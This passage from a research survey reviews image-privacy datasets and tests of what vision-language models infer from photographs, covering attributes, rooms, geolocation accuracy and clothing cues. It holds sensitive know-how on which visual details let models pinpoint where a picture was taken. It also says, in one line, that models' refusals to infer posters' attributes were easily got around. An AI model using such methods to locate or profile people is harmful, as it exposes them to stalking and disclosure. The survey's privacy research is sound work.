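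The model's errors give some idea of what it had learned. Orekondy and colleagues found that it associated wheeled metallic objects with both physical disability, presumably because of wheelchairs, and licence plates. It sometimes reported a plate when the photo showed only a car. It associated handwriting with documents and could miss writing on a wall. Clothing helped it detect that someone had an occupation or wore traditional dress, but the model had trouble telling one occupation or religion from another.

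*PriCBMs* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result, a mean average precision of 67.28. Its system compares the photograph and nine regions of it with 30 short descriptions for each attribute, then predicts the attributes from how well the descriptions match. The paper divides VISPR into training and test photographs differently, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the one from 2017. Still, a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 49.54 in the paper's tests, close to the 2017 figure.

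Most of the improvement came from a better image encoder, Long-CLIP, trained on captioned pictures. With a single layer of weights on top and no descriptions, this encoder already scored 66.50. The descriptions and regions improved the final yes-or-no decisions much more. Pei and colleagues measured these decisions with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Its average over the labels rose from 44.5 to 63.5.

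General-purpose VLMs are hard to assess on VISPR. The best open model that Pei and colleagues tried, from the Qwen2.5-VL family, had an average F1 of 40.7. Some of its errors may be disagreements about what the labels mean. For example, a VLM that takes "vehicle ownership" literally will not apply it to a taxi passenger.

Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 refused to answer for 74% of the photographs, Kimi K3 for 81% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 92%. On the photographs it answered, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 82.7 with all labels pooled but only 10.4 when averaged over the labels. It may have answered mostly photographs with a few common labels, but Pei and colleagues did not check this. These scores are weak evidence of what the model could infer if it did not refuse.

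### Labelling objects and regions

Annotators for DIPA2 rated individual objects in 1,304 images. They saw a list of the objects in each image, with a box around each one, and judged whether each object threatened privacy and, if so, how severely (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2025, *The Impact of Abstract and Object Tags on Image Privacy Classification*). The labels show which objects worried the annotators and, because four people rated every image, preserve some of their disagreement.

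DIPA2 has no label for the image as a whole, so researchers have assigned one in incompatible ways. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro took each annotator's highest threat and severity ratings in an image, averaged each over the four annotators, and called the image public if neither average was above the middle of its scale. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, treated every DIPA2 image as private because none had a "safe" label, so they had to leave the dataset out of their test of whether models can tell private images from safe ones.

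VizWiz-Priv, from 2019, contains photographs taken by blind people, who may not know what else is in the frame. Its labels cover private objects, such as faces and pregnancy tests, and private text, such as the writing on pill bottles, receipts and computer screens. They are also meant to help researchers recognise why private content is in a photograph. A photographer may include a pill bottle because they need someone to read the text on it, and hiding that text would prevent this.

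*Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (Samson and Barazani, 2024) criticises older datasets for inconsistent labels and introduces two small benchmarks, PrivBench and PrivBench-H, which cover only eight categories: debit cards, faces, fingerprints, licence plates, nudity, passports, private chats and tattoos. Annotators are unlikely to disagree about whether a picture shows a passport, so the labels should be more reliable. But a viewer can see all eight directly, so a model could do well on both benchmarks without being able to infer anyone's religion, income or home state.

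Newer benchmarks test inference itself. VIP consists of the Reddit photographs that Tömekçe and colleagues used, and MultiPriv, PAPI, PRISM and SopriBench test what models can conclude from combined cues or photographs. CPRT, the dataset from *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, has new labels for VISPR photographs.

| Dataset | Photographs | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| PicAlert | Flickr, early 2010 | Whether the image fits a definition of "private" |
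| PrivacyAlert | About 6,800 from Flickr | Whether workers would treat it as private if it were theirs |
| IPD | 34,562 from PicAlert and VISPR | Private or public |
| VISPR | 22,167, nearly all from Flickr | 67 attributes and "safe" |
| DIPA2 | 1,304 | Threat and severity ratings for each object |
| VizWiz-Priv | Taken by blind people | Private objects and text |
| PrivBench | Web images | Eight kinds of visible private content |
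| VIP | Reddit | Attributes that a viewer can infer, such as location |
| MultiPriv | Several images considered together | 36 attributes |
| CPRT | 6,736 from VISPR | 22 attributes that two VLMs agree can be inferred |
| PAPI, PRISM, SopriBench | Various | Attributes inferred from combined cues or photographs |

### What classifiers pick up from the labels

Xompero and Cavallaro's scene-only classifier did about as well on PrivacyAlert as far larger systems. They also tested a rule that needs no training on privacy labels and classifies a photograph as private if an object detector finds one or two people in it. The rule found 89% of the private photographs but wrongly flagged 40% of the public ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 75.4% for the scene-only classifier.

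The scene-only classifier made different mistakes. It labelled some pictures of a person on a beach or in a gym as public, although the annotators considered them private, apparently because it had learned that such places are public. Classifiers can therefore reach similar overall scores by counting people or by recognising places, and neither requires much understanding of why someone would want to keep a picture private.

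Part of what makes a photograph private may lie outside the image. The best PrivacyAlert result that Xompero and Cavallaro list, a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, came from a system that also used the tags people had added to their pictures on Flickr. Its developers had a few more photographs to work with, because some have since disappeared, but this is unlikely to explain the seven-point lead.

Baranouskaya and Cavallaro examined what kind of information predicts each dataset's labels. They tagged the photographs with a commercial program and sorted the tags by how concrete people find them. The concrete tags included "skin" and "machine gun", and the abstract ones included "spirituality" and "anniversary". They then trained small classifiers to predict "private" or "public" from 1 to 25 tags per photograph, using only concrete tags, only abstract tags or a mixture.

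On PrivacyAlert, abstract tags gave an F1 score about four percentage points higher on average than concrete tags when each photograph had up to five tags, and five abstract tags were as useful as eleven concrete ones. The advantage disappeared with more than ten tags. On VISPR, the type of tag made hardly any difference, though concrete tags were very slightly better when there were few. On DIPA2, a mixture of the two was best for short descriptions, but the results varied a lot because the dataset is small.

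Baranouskaya and Cavallaro link these results to the instructions given to annotators. PrivacyAlert workers judge a whole situation, which a word like "anniversary" may sum up better than a list of objects, while VISPR's annotators check whether particular things are present. With a single tag, the VISPR classifiers came within about eight points of their score with 25 tags. That tag may often have just indicated that a person was in the picture, since most VISPR attributes require one.

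The cut-off for concrete words was so strict that "kiss", "actress" and "football" fell into the abstract group, while "soccer" counted as concrete. The experiment therefore compares words for clearly physical things with all other words, including those for actions and roles. Even so, it suggests that a classifier trained on one dataset may rely on the wrong kind of evidence in another.

### Putting the datasets into common categories

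Tsaprazlis and colleagues tried to make the datasets comparable by mapping their labels onto one taxonomy, which they based on privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. It has six broad categories, with the most serious first:

1. Biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints.
2. Images of children.
3. Personally identifiable information, which has seven subcategories, including medical data, legal identifiers and demographic details.
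4. Legally sensitive content, such as nudity and violence.
5. Personal life, including home interiors and recognisable locations.
6. People who happen to be in the background.

In the mapping, VISPR has no label for children, and DIPA2 has none for medical information, although it does have labels for food, toys and tables. The share of private images ranges from 24% in the part of PrivacyAlert's test set that Tsaprazlis and colleagues could use, to about 63% in VISPR's test set, to 100% in DIPA2 as they interpreted it.

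The mapping sometimes puts labels with different meanings in the same category. PrivacyAlert has no published attribute labels, so the mapping relies on keywords such as "messy hair" and "forced smile", which it counts as biometric data alongside VISPR's fingerprints. It also separates related VISPR labels, counting landmarks as location identifiers but partial locations, such as a street name, as legal identifiers. For background people, it uses VISPR's "spectators" label, which covers people watching an event such as a concert, so a model that correctly detects a passer-by in a picture without spectators is marked wrong.

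Tsaprazlis and colleagues gave the taxonomy to five small open VLMs, now several generations old, and asked which categories applied. The best, a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 27 on VISPR, 14 on PrivacyAlert and 26 on DIPA2. On VISPR, it found 92% of the images with a background-people label, but only 10% of the images it flagged had that label. It reported biometric data in 2% of the images that contained it. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that the models often confused the subject of a picture with a bystander. Those are real errors, but the mapping probably makes the model look worse at spotting bystanders than it was.

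### Real, withheld and synthetic photographs

A realistic test of privacy needs photographs of real people that reveal something private. VISPR, for example, includes 50 credit card pictures from Twitter. The people who posted them may have regretted it and deleted them, but copies in a research dataset stay available. A licence doesn't show that everyone in a picture consented, because it normally comes from the photographer, and the others may not know about it.

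PrivacyAlert contains links to photographs instead of copies. If an owner removes a picture from Flickr, anyone who downloads the dataset later won't get it. This respects the owner's decision, but over time researchers end up testing their models on different photographs. Xompero and Cavallaro could no longer obtain seven of the images. Corrupted files left Tsaprazlis and colleagues with 1,579 of the 1,800 test images.

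The private content in VizWiz-Priv is blurred, which would protect a photographer whose bank card was in the frame. But Tsaprazlis and colleagues could not use the dataset to test VLMs, because the models would need to see the private content to reason about it.

Researchers can also withhold all or part of a dataset. This prevents strangers from studying the photographs, but it also prevents researchers outside the team from checking the labels or rerunning the test when a better model appears. Withholding labels alone still limits what others can learn. PrivacyAlert's ten categories and its original four-way answers are not public, so outsiders can't find out whether workers disagreed more about medical pictures than about parties.

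Privacy also limits who can do the labelling. For CPRT, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the photographs, and 17 trusted collaborators checked 65 of them. The researchers didn't crowdsource this check because the content was sensitive. Agreement was above 90% for attributes such as medical and financial information, but only 55% to 68% for more subjective ones such as ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. The check is enough to cast doubt on the subjective labels, but it covers too few images to measure how reliable each one is.

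Synthetic data does not expose real people's private information. Samson and Barazani trained VLMs on a few hundred examples from PrivTune, which includes dialogues written by GPT-4, and the models improved on all of their benchmarks. Using invented dialogues may not matter much for a task like recognising a passport. However, the benchmark images come from LAION-5B, a large collection of web pictures that developers use for training, so some models may already have been trained on the test images.

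Invented data is less suitable for measuring inference. Suppose a team invents a nurse with a modest income and uses an image generator to draw the nurse's flat. The label is correct by design, and no real nurse is at risk. But the generator fills the flat with whatever its training data associates with nurses and modest incomes, and a VLM trained on similar data may recover the profile from the same associations. A high score would show that the two models share these associations, but measuring how often the associations are correct would still require photographs of real nurses' flats.

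## What do rooms, backgrounds and activities give away?

The background of a photograph can reveal what kind of place it shows and where that place is. Either fact can be sensitive on its own. A picture taken in a hospital ward may suggest an illness even if nobody can tell which hospital it is, and a picture of an ordinary front door may lead a stalker to someone's street.

### Types of place

The scene recognisers described earlier score each photograph on 365 types of place. They learned these categories from Places, a database that Bolei Zhou and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 2010s. The team searched the web for the name of each type of place combined with hundreds of adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", so that the pictures would vary. Paid workers then judged whether each picture showed that type of place. The standard training set has about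 1.8 million photographs, with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 for each category.

The networks the team trained on these photographs ranked the right category first for about 55% of new pictures and in the top five for about 85%. Random guessing would put the right category first about 0.3% of the time. Many of the categories overlap, so some errors, such as calling a living room a television room, rarely matter. Mistaking a hotel room for a hospital room is much more serious.

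Clinics and places of worship are sensitive because of what people usually do there, although not everyone in them is a patient or a believer. A bedroom is sensitive because people keep things there that they don't expect strangers to see. Recognising the room itself discloses almost nothing, since nearly everyone has one.

Shelters for people fleeing a violent partner are the hardest case for a scene recogniser. The 365 categories include dormitory rooms and youth hostels but not these shelters, so a program would probably label a picture of one as a bedroom or a hostel. If someone works out which building it is, everybody who lives there is at risk, including people who are not in the picture. A privacy filter that relies on the type of place would miss that risk.

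A VLM may not treat such places with more care, even though it has the information to do so. Yang and colleagues tested how precisely 14 leading models would locate pictures in different situations. In sensitive situations, the models often gave more detail about the location than people considered appropriate.

### Activities in a still photograph

Recognising an activity is harder from a single picture than from a video, because a picture doesn't show movement. Someone with a glass near their mouth may be about to drink or may have just finished. Programs therefore rely on posture, objects and surroundings.

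Drinking is one of the activities in Stanford 40, a 2011 dataset of 9,532 photographs of people doing 40 everyday things. In 2015, Georgia Gkioxari and colleagues tested a network called R*CNN on it. To identify each person's activity, the network used the person's body and the one other region of the picture that helped most, such as a cup. Its mean average precision was 90.9, with scores for single activities ranging from 70.5 for texting to 100 for playing the violin. A violin is large and has few other uses. A phone is small, and people hold it in much the same way to text as to read.

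These scores come from a set in which every picture shows one of the 40 activities, usually quite clearly. An ordinary album would also include people holding a cup for a friend or posing with an empty one. "Drinking" in this dataset covers water and coffee as well as beer, so finding out whether a person drinks alcohol requires identifying what is in the glass. Finding out whether they drink too much also requires evidence about other days.

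The same gap exists for other sensitive activities. A model can recognise a protest from the placards and the crowd, but the person in the foreground may be a reporter or a passer-by. A photograph shows an activity on one occasion, whereas the private attributes people worry about, such as political opinions and illnesses, last longer.

### What VLMs inferred from rooms on Reddit

Tömekçe and colleagues were the first to systematically test what VLMs can infer about people from pictures that mostly don't show them. The models they used are about three years old, so the scores are of historical interest, but the experiment's design is still useful for understanding what such scores can mean.

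The researchers collected pictures from sections of Reddit that seemed likely to have suitable ones, and labelled the pictures themselves so that outside workers would not see them. They had unlimited time for labelling and could search the web, for example for similar images, but the picture had to be their only source about the person who posted it. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels for eight attributes. They excluded more sensitive attributes, such as mental health and race, on ethical grounds.

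They then asked seven models about one attribute at a time. GPT-4V gave the right answer for 77.6% of the labels. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, reached 66.4%, Google's Gemini-Pro 60.8%, and the weakest, LLaVA 1.5, about 53%. Some models refused many questions when asked plainly, but these refusals were easy to get around.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V correct | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
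| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | Male or female |
| Place of the image | 92 | 79.3% | At least the right country |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | A range that overlaps the label by more than half |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | The right one of five bands |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% | At least the right country |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | The right one of six levels |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | The same job or a very similar one |
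| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | Partner or no partner |

Income was the hardest attribute for GPT-4V, and no model got more than half of the income labels right. Random guessing among the five income bands would be right 20% of the time, but always naming the most common band could do considerably better. GPT-4V did extremely well at inferring sex, while Gemini-Pro scored only 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Gemini-Pro often replied that it could not infer anyone's sex from a picture without a person in it, which many people would consider the most sensible answer but which was counted as wrong.

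A few of the pictures showed a hand, part of a body or a reflection. GPT-4V was right on 88.9% of the 54 labels from these pictures and 76.4% of the 500 labels from pictures with nobody visible, so glimpses of people do not explain the overall result.

Generous scoring of locations explains more of it. If the label was a city and the model named only the country, the answer still counted as correct. GPT-4V got 58.4% of places of residence and 34.8% of image locations right at the label's level of detail, usually a city or state. If location answers had to be that precise, its overall score would fall from 77.6% to about 66%.

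Zooming in on details raised GPT-4V's precise accuracy from 58.4% to 64.9% for the place of residence (five more correct answers out of 77) and from 34.8% to 39.1% for the place of the image (four more out of 92). It didn't improve the share of residences for which the model got at least the country right.

The annotators had to search the web to determine 133 of the labels, nearly all of them locations. GPT-4V got about 80% of these right without searching.

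Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours labelling the pictures, work they value at $1,400. GPT-4V went through them in five minutes for $12. They consider this drop in time and cost the most important change, because most people who posted under a pseudonym used to be protected by the fact that nobody would spend hours studying their pictures.

#### What the 77.6% measures

The test includes only pictures from which annotators could infer something, and an attribute is labelled only if a person could infer it from the picture and the poster's comments didn't contradict it. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of all photographs that disclose something. For example, if annotators could infer an occupation from 5% of ordinary photographs (an invented figure), a model that was correct on 77% of those would find the occupation in about 4% of all photographs, plus any in which it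 noticed something the annotators had missed.

Because of this selection, the experiment also couldn't measure how often a model raises false alarms. Every question had an answer, so a model never lost points for inventing one. In real use, someone might ask for the income of everyone who posts a picture of a sofa, and the model might name a figure with nothing to support it.

The comments are a better check for some attributes than for others. People on Reddit often mention a partner or a home town, but far fewer mention their salary. If the comments don't mention income, the annotator inferred the label from the room alone, and a model can match it by making the same assumptions about what rich people's rooms look like. The same applies to sex when the poster never mentions it.

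The dataset, VIP, is not public, so outsiders can't run newer models on it. But the researchers found that the models' ranking on VIP closely followed their ranking on MMMU, a general test of reasoning about images, and they expected later models to infer more. Many later tests of location inference provide evidence about that prediction.

### How researchers measure geolocation

Geolocation is easier to score than income, because a photograph has one true position. A researcher asks the model for coordinates, calculates the distance to the true ones, and reports the share of guesses that fall within a threshold. The usual thresholds are 1 km for a street, 25 km for a city, 200 km for a region, 750 km for a country and 2,500 km for a continent. Even the 1 km threshold is loose for many purposes, since a circle of that radius can contain thousands of homes.

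Privacy International published its report in February 2026 as part of a project that the UK AI Security Institute funded. Its university partners had tested 25 VLMs, and Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, give the details. They removed all metadata and used four sets of pictures. The best model on each was OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

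- On pictures that resemble social media posts, it placed 61% within 1 km.
- On two sets of Flickr photographs, it placed 23.2% and 19.1% within 1 km.
- On 500 street views from around the world, it placed 11.6% within 100 km.

The widely reported 61% comes from the first set, where about 85% of the pictures contain text. Many of the guesses may have come from reading the name of a shop or restaurant and knowing where it is. Every score on this set is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 pictures from a collection of 1,000. A sample that small has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. Still, people do post pictures with readable signs, and for those the risk was already high in 2025.

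The model that placed most of the social media pictures within 1 km missed nearly nine out of ten street views by more than 100 km. Street views come from a car-mounted camera that photographs whatever is there, interesting or not, and often that is an empty road. Geolocation accuracy depends at least as much on the type of picture as on the model.

#### KoreaGEO

Worldwide tests can hide large differences within a country. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) introduced *KoreaGEO*, a dataset of 1,080 street views from South Korea. The researchers divided the country into Seoul, its satellite cities, regional centres such as Busan, and smaller towns and rural areas. In each group, they selected 30 images for each of nine types of place. They tested ten models from April 2025 on the dataset.

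The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 3.5% of the pictures within 100 metres, 15.9% within 1 km, 42.2% within 20 km and 66.9% within 100 km. The 100 km figure is less impressive because a quarter of the pictures come from Seoul and another quarter from the cities around it. A program that always answered "Seoul" would be within 100 km about half the time.

The models did lean towards that answer. Wang and colleagues found that in most of the errors, the models placed pictures from the satellite cities and regional centres in Seoul. This may give someone from a provincial city some accidental protection, but it also makes a confident answer of "Seoul" weaker evidence than an equally confident answer naming a small town.

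The researchers repeated the test with captions written by a language model. Everyday captions made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 16.6% of the pictures within 1 km, up from 15.9%, and GPT-4o placed 5.8%, down from 7.6%. Captions that mentioned the place or somewhere near it gave away most of the answer, and with them Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 98.0% of the pictures within 20 km and 56.5% within 1 km, but only 8.5% within 100 metres.

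### Results for current models

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, from tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in October and November 2026. The tests used two sets of pictures, 4,536 Flickr photographs and 5,000 street views. The table gives the share of pictures that each model placed within each distance of the true location.

| Model and pictures | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
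|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Flickr | 24.3% | 41.0% | 54.9% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Flickr | 17.2% | 29.0% | 40.3% | 56.3% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, street views | 7.0% | 15.7% | 37.2% | 64.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, street views | 6.1% | 11.7% | 26.8% | 53.4% | 77.5% |

Even the street-view figures within 1 km overstate how well models recognize places, because 274 of the 5,000 pictures have GPS coordinates printed on them, which a model only has to read. If Gemini 3.8 Flash read all of these correctly, it placed only about 1.6% of the other street views within 1 km. A small open model from the Qwen2.5-VL family placed 4.4% of all the pictures within 1 km and only 4.9% within 25 km, which would make sense if it read the printed coordinates and could locate almost nothing else precisely.

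The Flickr result is more worrying, because people chose to take and share those pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 7.5% of them within 100 metres. The photographs have been online with their coordinates for years, so the models could have memorised some of the locations. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues counted guesses within 10 metres of the true position. Each model came that close on only about 0.5% of the photographs, compared with 14.4% for a retrieval system whose database contained some of them. Exact recall of coordinates is therefore unlikely to explain much, although a model could still remember roughly where a picture was taken.

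Models have improved at locating street views. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed a larger share of them within 25 km of the true location than GPT-4.1 had placed within 100 km the year before, on a different sample from the same collection. But GPT-5 did worse on some pictures than the older o4-mini-high in trials by the investigative group Bellingcat, according to an account published by GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists. GPT-5 put one city street in the wrong country, while o4-mini-high found the right street.

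#### Ordinary pictures without landmarks

Locating a Flickr photograph of the Eiffel Tower tells us little about the risk to someone who posts a picture of their neighbourhood. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world and removed those with famous landmarks or anything that directly stated the location. They gave two inexpensive models access to web search and had them work in stages.

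Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of these pictures within 1 km of their true location, 58.5% within 25 km and 78.9% within 200 km. GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% within 1 km and 48.4% within 25 km. Locating a picture cost between 12 and 17 cents. Half of Gemini 3 Flash's guesses were off by less than about 9 km, but its average error was 521 km because the bad guesses were often on the wrong side of a continent.

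How the researchers used the models had a large effect on the results. When they only asked GPT-5 mini where a picture was taken, it placed 7.6% of pictures within 1 km of the correct location. Web search raised this to 11.1%, and the full procedure raised it to 17.0%. At 25 km, web search alone made the model slightly less accurate. Tests that ask a single question may therefore underestimate what a determined person could find out, particularly at short distances.

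Shi and colleagues also looked at which clues the model listed. For pictures it placed within 1 km, it listed signs in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66% and architecture in 56%. For pictures it could place only roughly, it listed mainly the general environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). The clues a model lists may not be the ones that determined its answer, but the pattern agrees with the zooming experiment on Reddit pictures. The whole scene narrows the location to a region, and small details identify the street. Shi and colleagues use this to mislead models by editing such details.

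All 525 pictures and most of the street views were taken outdoors, so there is much less evidence about locating rooms, although a tool called Raven is built to do this. A hotel room or a kitchen has no skyline or vegetation, so a model has to rely on sockets, appliances, packaging and whatever is visible through the window. If there is a person in the picture, their clothing can also affect the guess.

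### When a model recognises the photographer

For years, specialised systems gave the best results in geolocation. Some of them compare a new photograph with millions of others whose positions are known, and return the position of the most similar one. Jiang and colleagues found that these systems had been helped by having other pictures from the same photographers they were tested on. In four of the five standard test sets they examined, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the training data or the database.

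Pictures by one photographer tend to come from the same region and the same camera, so a system can work out where a picture was taken by recognising the photographer's style. To measure this effect, the researchers removed the test photographers' other pictures and, for comparison, the same number of pictures at random. Random removal barely changed the results on street views. With the photographers' other pictures removed, PLONK, a leading system, named the right country for 46.6% of the street views, down from 73.2%. GeoRanker, another leading system, placed 12.1% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km of the correct location, down from 25.1%.

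The general-purpose VLMs don't use this database, so their scores stayed the same, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol moved up to first and second place on both sets. Anyone who judged the risk from the old rankings would have worried more about specialised software that few people have than about products anyone can use.

For 568 Flickr photographs, the closest match in the database was another picture by the same person, and copying that picture's location was right within 1 km for 78.2% of them. Using the best match from somebody else instead lowered this to 5.3%.

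Jiang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the tests, and it is one if the aim is to measure whether a system can recognise places. It also matters for privacy, because a new picture without coordinates is easier to locate when the person posting it has already shared many pictures with coordinates, even if they post the new one under another name.

Im2GPS3k, the only test set in their audit without this problem, has 2,997 pictures from 198 photographers, so a few people's holiday photos can shift the score. It is the larger of the two Flickr sets that Grainge and colleagues used, on which GPT-4.1 placed 19.1% of pictures within 1 km of their true location.

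### Comparisons with people

Whether models are better than people at locating photographs depends on which people. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models with finalists in the world championship of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a street view was taken. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score falls exponentially with distance. An error of 100 km lowers it by about 320 points.

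Over 42 championship rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 km. Players had a map on which to place their guess but only one minute, while models had no map but could take up to 40 steps to turn, zoom and move along the road. Counting only the better finalist in each round also makes the human average higher than a single expert's would be.

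Models easily beat a less demanding human reference in *GeoAgent* (2026), which also let them explore street views. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1% of the time, compared with 996 km and 7.1% for the human reference. Few people who post a picture online need to worry about a GeoGuessr finalist trying to locate it, so this second comparison probably better reflects how models change their risk.

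Both tests suggest that models need to see surprisingly little of a place to locate it. In Mao and colleagues' coordinate tasks, the four best models averaged about three moves or fewer along the road per picture, and in *GeoAgent*, unlimited exploration did not meaningfully improve results. When Mao and colleagues cut each view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Cropping a picture before posting it may therefore do little against the strongest models, unless the crop removes the detail that identifies the place.

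Some low scores in this test reflect caution or indecision. Across all models, 45.7% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or said it did not know. On the researchers' own set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the locations it answered. It may have answered only the easier ones, but its overall score is still a poor guide to what it could infer.

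### McAfee's 87% and 91%

The highest reported accuracy figures for locating photographs come from McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud. *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (2026) tested two free models that run on a user's own computer on 21,236 travel pictures. Gemma 3 27B named the right city and country for 87% of them, and Qwen3 VL 30B for 91%.

These figures have no distance threshold, so they aren't comparable with those above. A guess anywhere in Greater London would count as correct for a picture of London, but a guess one town away from a small place would not. The pictures came from public image collections, so the models may have been trained on some of them. McAfee also reports that landmarks and popular destinations were the easiest to identify, and travel pictures contain plenty of both.

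Other results make it unlikely that the figures hold for ordinary pictures. *GeoAgent* also tested Gemma 3 27B, and even the best model there, Gemini 3 Flash, named the right city only about half the time. Its pictures were street views, which are harder, but the gap shows how much accuracy can depend on the choice of pictures.

McAfee also had a better test set, 102 pictures that its staff contributed and had never posted publicly, so the models could not have memorised the pictures themselves. The company describes some successes, such as Claude tracing a close-up of tulips to the Keukenhof gardens in the Netherlands, but gives no accuracy figure for this set. It says only that accuracy was somewhat lower when employees tried their own pictures on public chatbots, and that the models still often got the country right.

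## What does clothing reveal about the person wearing it?

Clothing is easier to link to a person than a background is, because the person is wearing it. It can reveal facts about the wearer, such as a job or an illness, or show that two photographs are of the same person. The evidence is much better for matching people than for learning facts about them. Programs can often track someone across cameras by clothes and build when the face is hidden, but most tests of what clothing reveals about jobs or social groups use labels that nobody checked with the people pictured.

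### How programs recognise clothing

Clothing recognition means detecting garments and accessories and describing their type, colour, pattern or style. A program first has to find the people. In *StreetStyle*, a study of how people dress around the world, Matzen, Bala and Snavely (2017) collected more than 100 million photographs posted on Instagram between 2013 and 2016. They used one detector to find faces and another to find bodies, then matched the two with a simple rule based on distance. They kept only people whose face and torso were both visible, which left 14.5 million cropped pictures.

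The next step is to separate the garments, which researchers call parsing. A parsing program assigns each pixel of the outfit to a category such as shirt or sweater. As Aghaei, Parezzan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Clothing and People*, most of these programs first locate the shoulders, elbows, knees and other joints and connect them into a skeleton. The skeleton helps because a sleeve should follow an arm, but it makes parsing unreliable when part of the body is outside the frame or when a long dress hides the knees. Training data is slow to produce, since a person needs 15 minutes to an hour to label every pixel of one image.

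Many systems skip parsing and describe the whole crop at once. Matzen's team paid online workers to answer questions about 27,000 of the people, such as whether they wore a hat. Five workers answered each question, and the team kept an answer only if at least three agreed. The team then trained a convolutional neural network on these answers to predict 12 attributes.

DeepFashion, the standard dataset of the late 2010s, contains more than 200,000 images from online fashion websites, with labels for 1,000 attributes such as "leather", "floral" and "pink". *Fashion Forward* (Al-Halah, Stiefelhagen and Grauman, 2017) trained a network on it that reached an average AUC of 83%. This means that, given one image with an attribute and one without, the network scores the first higher about 83% of the time. Pictures on fashion websites are relatively clean and well organised, so a network will probably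 do worse on a dim snapshot of a party.

Style is harder to define because it is a combination of attributes. Both teams used a program to find attributes that often occur together. Al-Halah and colleagues found 30 styles for each of three types of garment, and treated each garment as a mixture of them. Matzen and colleagues sorted 5.4 million people into 400 clusters, one of which consists largely of people with glasses and white printed T-shirts. The program doesn't name the clusters, so someone has to look at the pictures and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

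The table shows how well the *StreetStyle* network did on test pictures, compared with a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Attribute | Network correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 98.2% | 86.3% |
| Necktie | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| Hat | 95.9% | 90.4% |
| Scarf | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Pattern (6 options) | 85.3% | 71.7% |
| Main colour (13 options) | 68.8% | 19.7% |
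| Type of garment (7 options) | 66.1% | 24.1% |

The network was right about 99% of the people without a necktie but only 65% of the people with one. Its overall necktie score still looks excellent because most people in the pictures aren't wearing one. Simply counting its answers would underestimate how many people wear ties, so the researchers adjusted its scores before calculating any trends.

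None of the 12 attributes covers religious dress or medical aids. The network did generalize beyond its labels, since its "hat" category also picked up the caps and turbans of men's national dress in Oman. It could not reliably tell glasses from sunglasses, which nobody had labelled separately. But a user can ask a current VLM directly whether anyone in a picture is wearing a hearing aid.

### How firmly clothing discloses something

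Some garments are much better evidence than others, and all of them have innocent alternatives.

| Type of cue | Example | What a viewer may conclude | How that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or a badge | Conference badge with a name and company | The wearer's name and employer | The wearer borrowed the badge or has since changed jobs |
| Uniform | Police uniform | The wearer is a police officer | The wearer is an actor, or a security guard in similar clothes |
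| Religious dress | Kippah, a Jewish skullcap | The wearer is Jewish | The wearer is a guest at a synagogue or a Jewish wedding |
| Medical aid | Glucose sensor on the upper arm | The wearer has diabetes | The wearer is healthy and wants to track the effects of food or exercise |
| Style or price | Designer handbag | The wearer is rich | The bag is a gift, second-hand, rented or fake |

The rows are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest evidence, but there are many exceptions. Text on a badge that an organiser printed for one person is strong evidence, while a university's name on a sweatshirt is weak evidence because anyone can buy one. A police uniform is better evidence than a white coat, partly because many countries punish people who impersonate the police, whereas wearing a white coat as a costume is generally accepted.

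The strength of a cue can also change over time. When only people with diabetes wore glucose sensors, a white sensor disc on someone's arm was close to proof of the disease. Companies now sell the sensors to people without diabetes, so the disc is weaker evidence. A model that learned the association from older pictures and text may overestimate the chance that the wearer has diabetes.

For looser signals, it helps to separate what the wearer is like from what observers think. Aghaei and colleagues do this with the lens model, which they adapt from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The model distinguishes three correlations:

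- Ecological validity is the correlation between the wearer's actual state and the clothing.
- Representational validity is the correlation between the clothing and what observers conclude from it.
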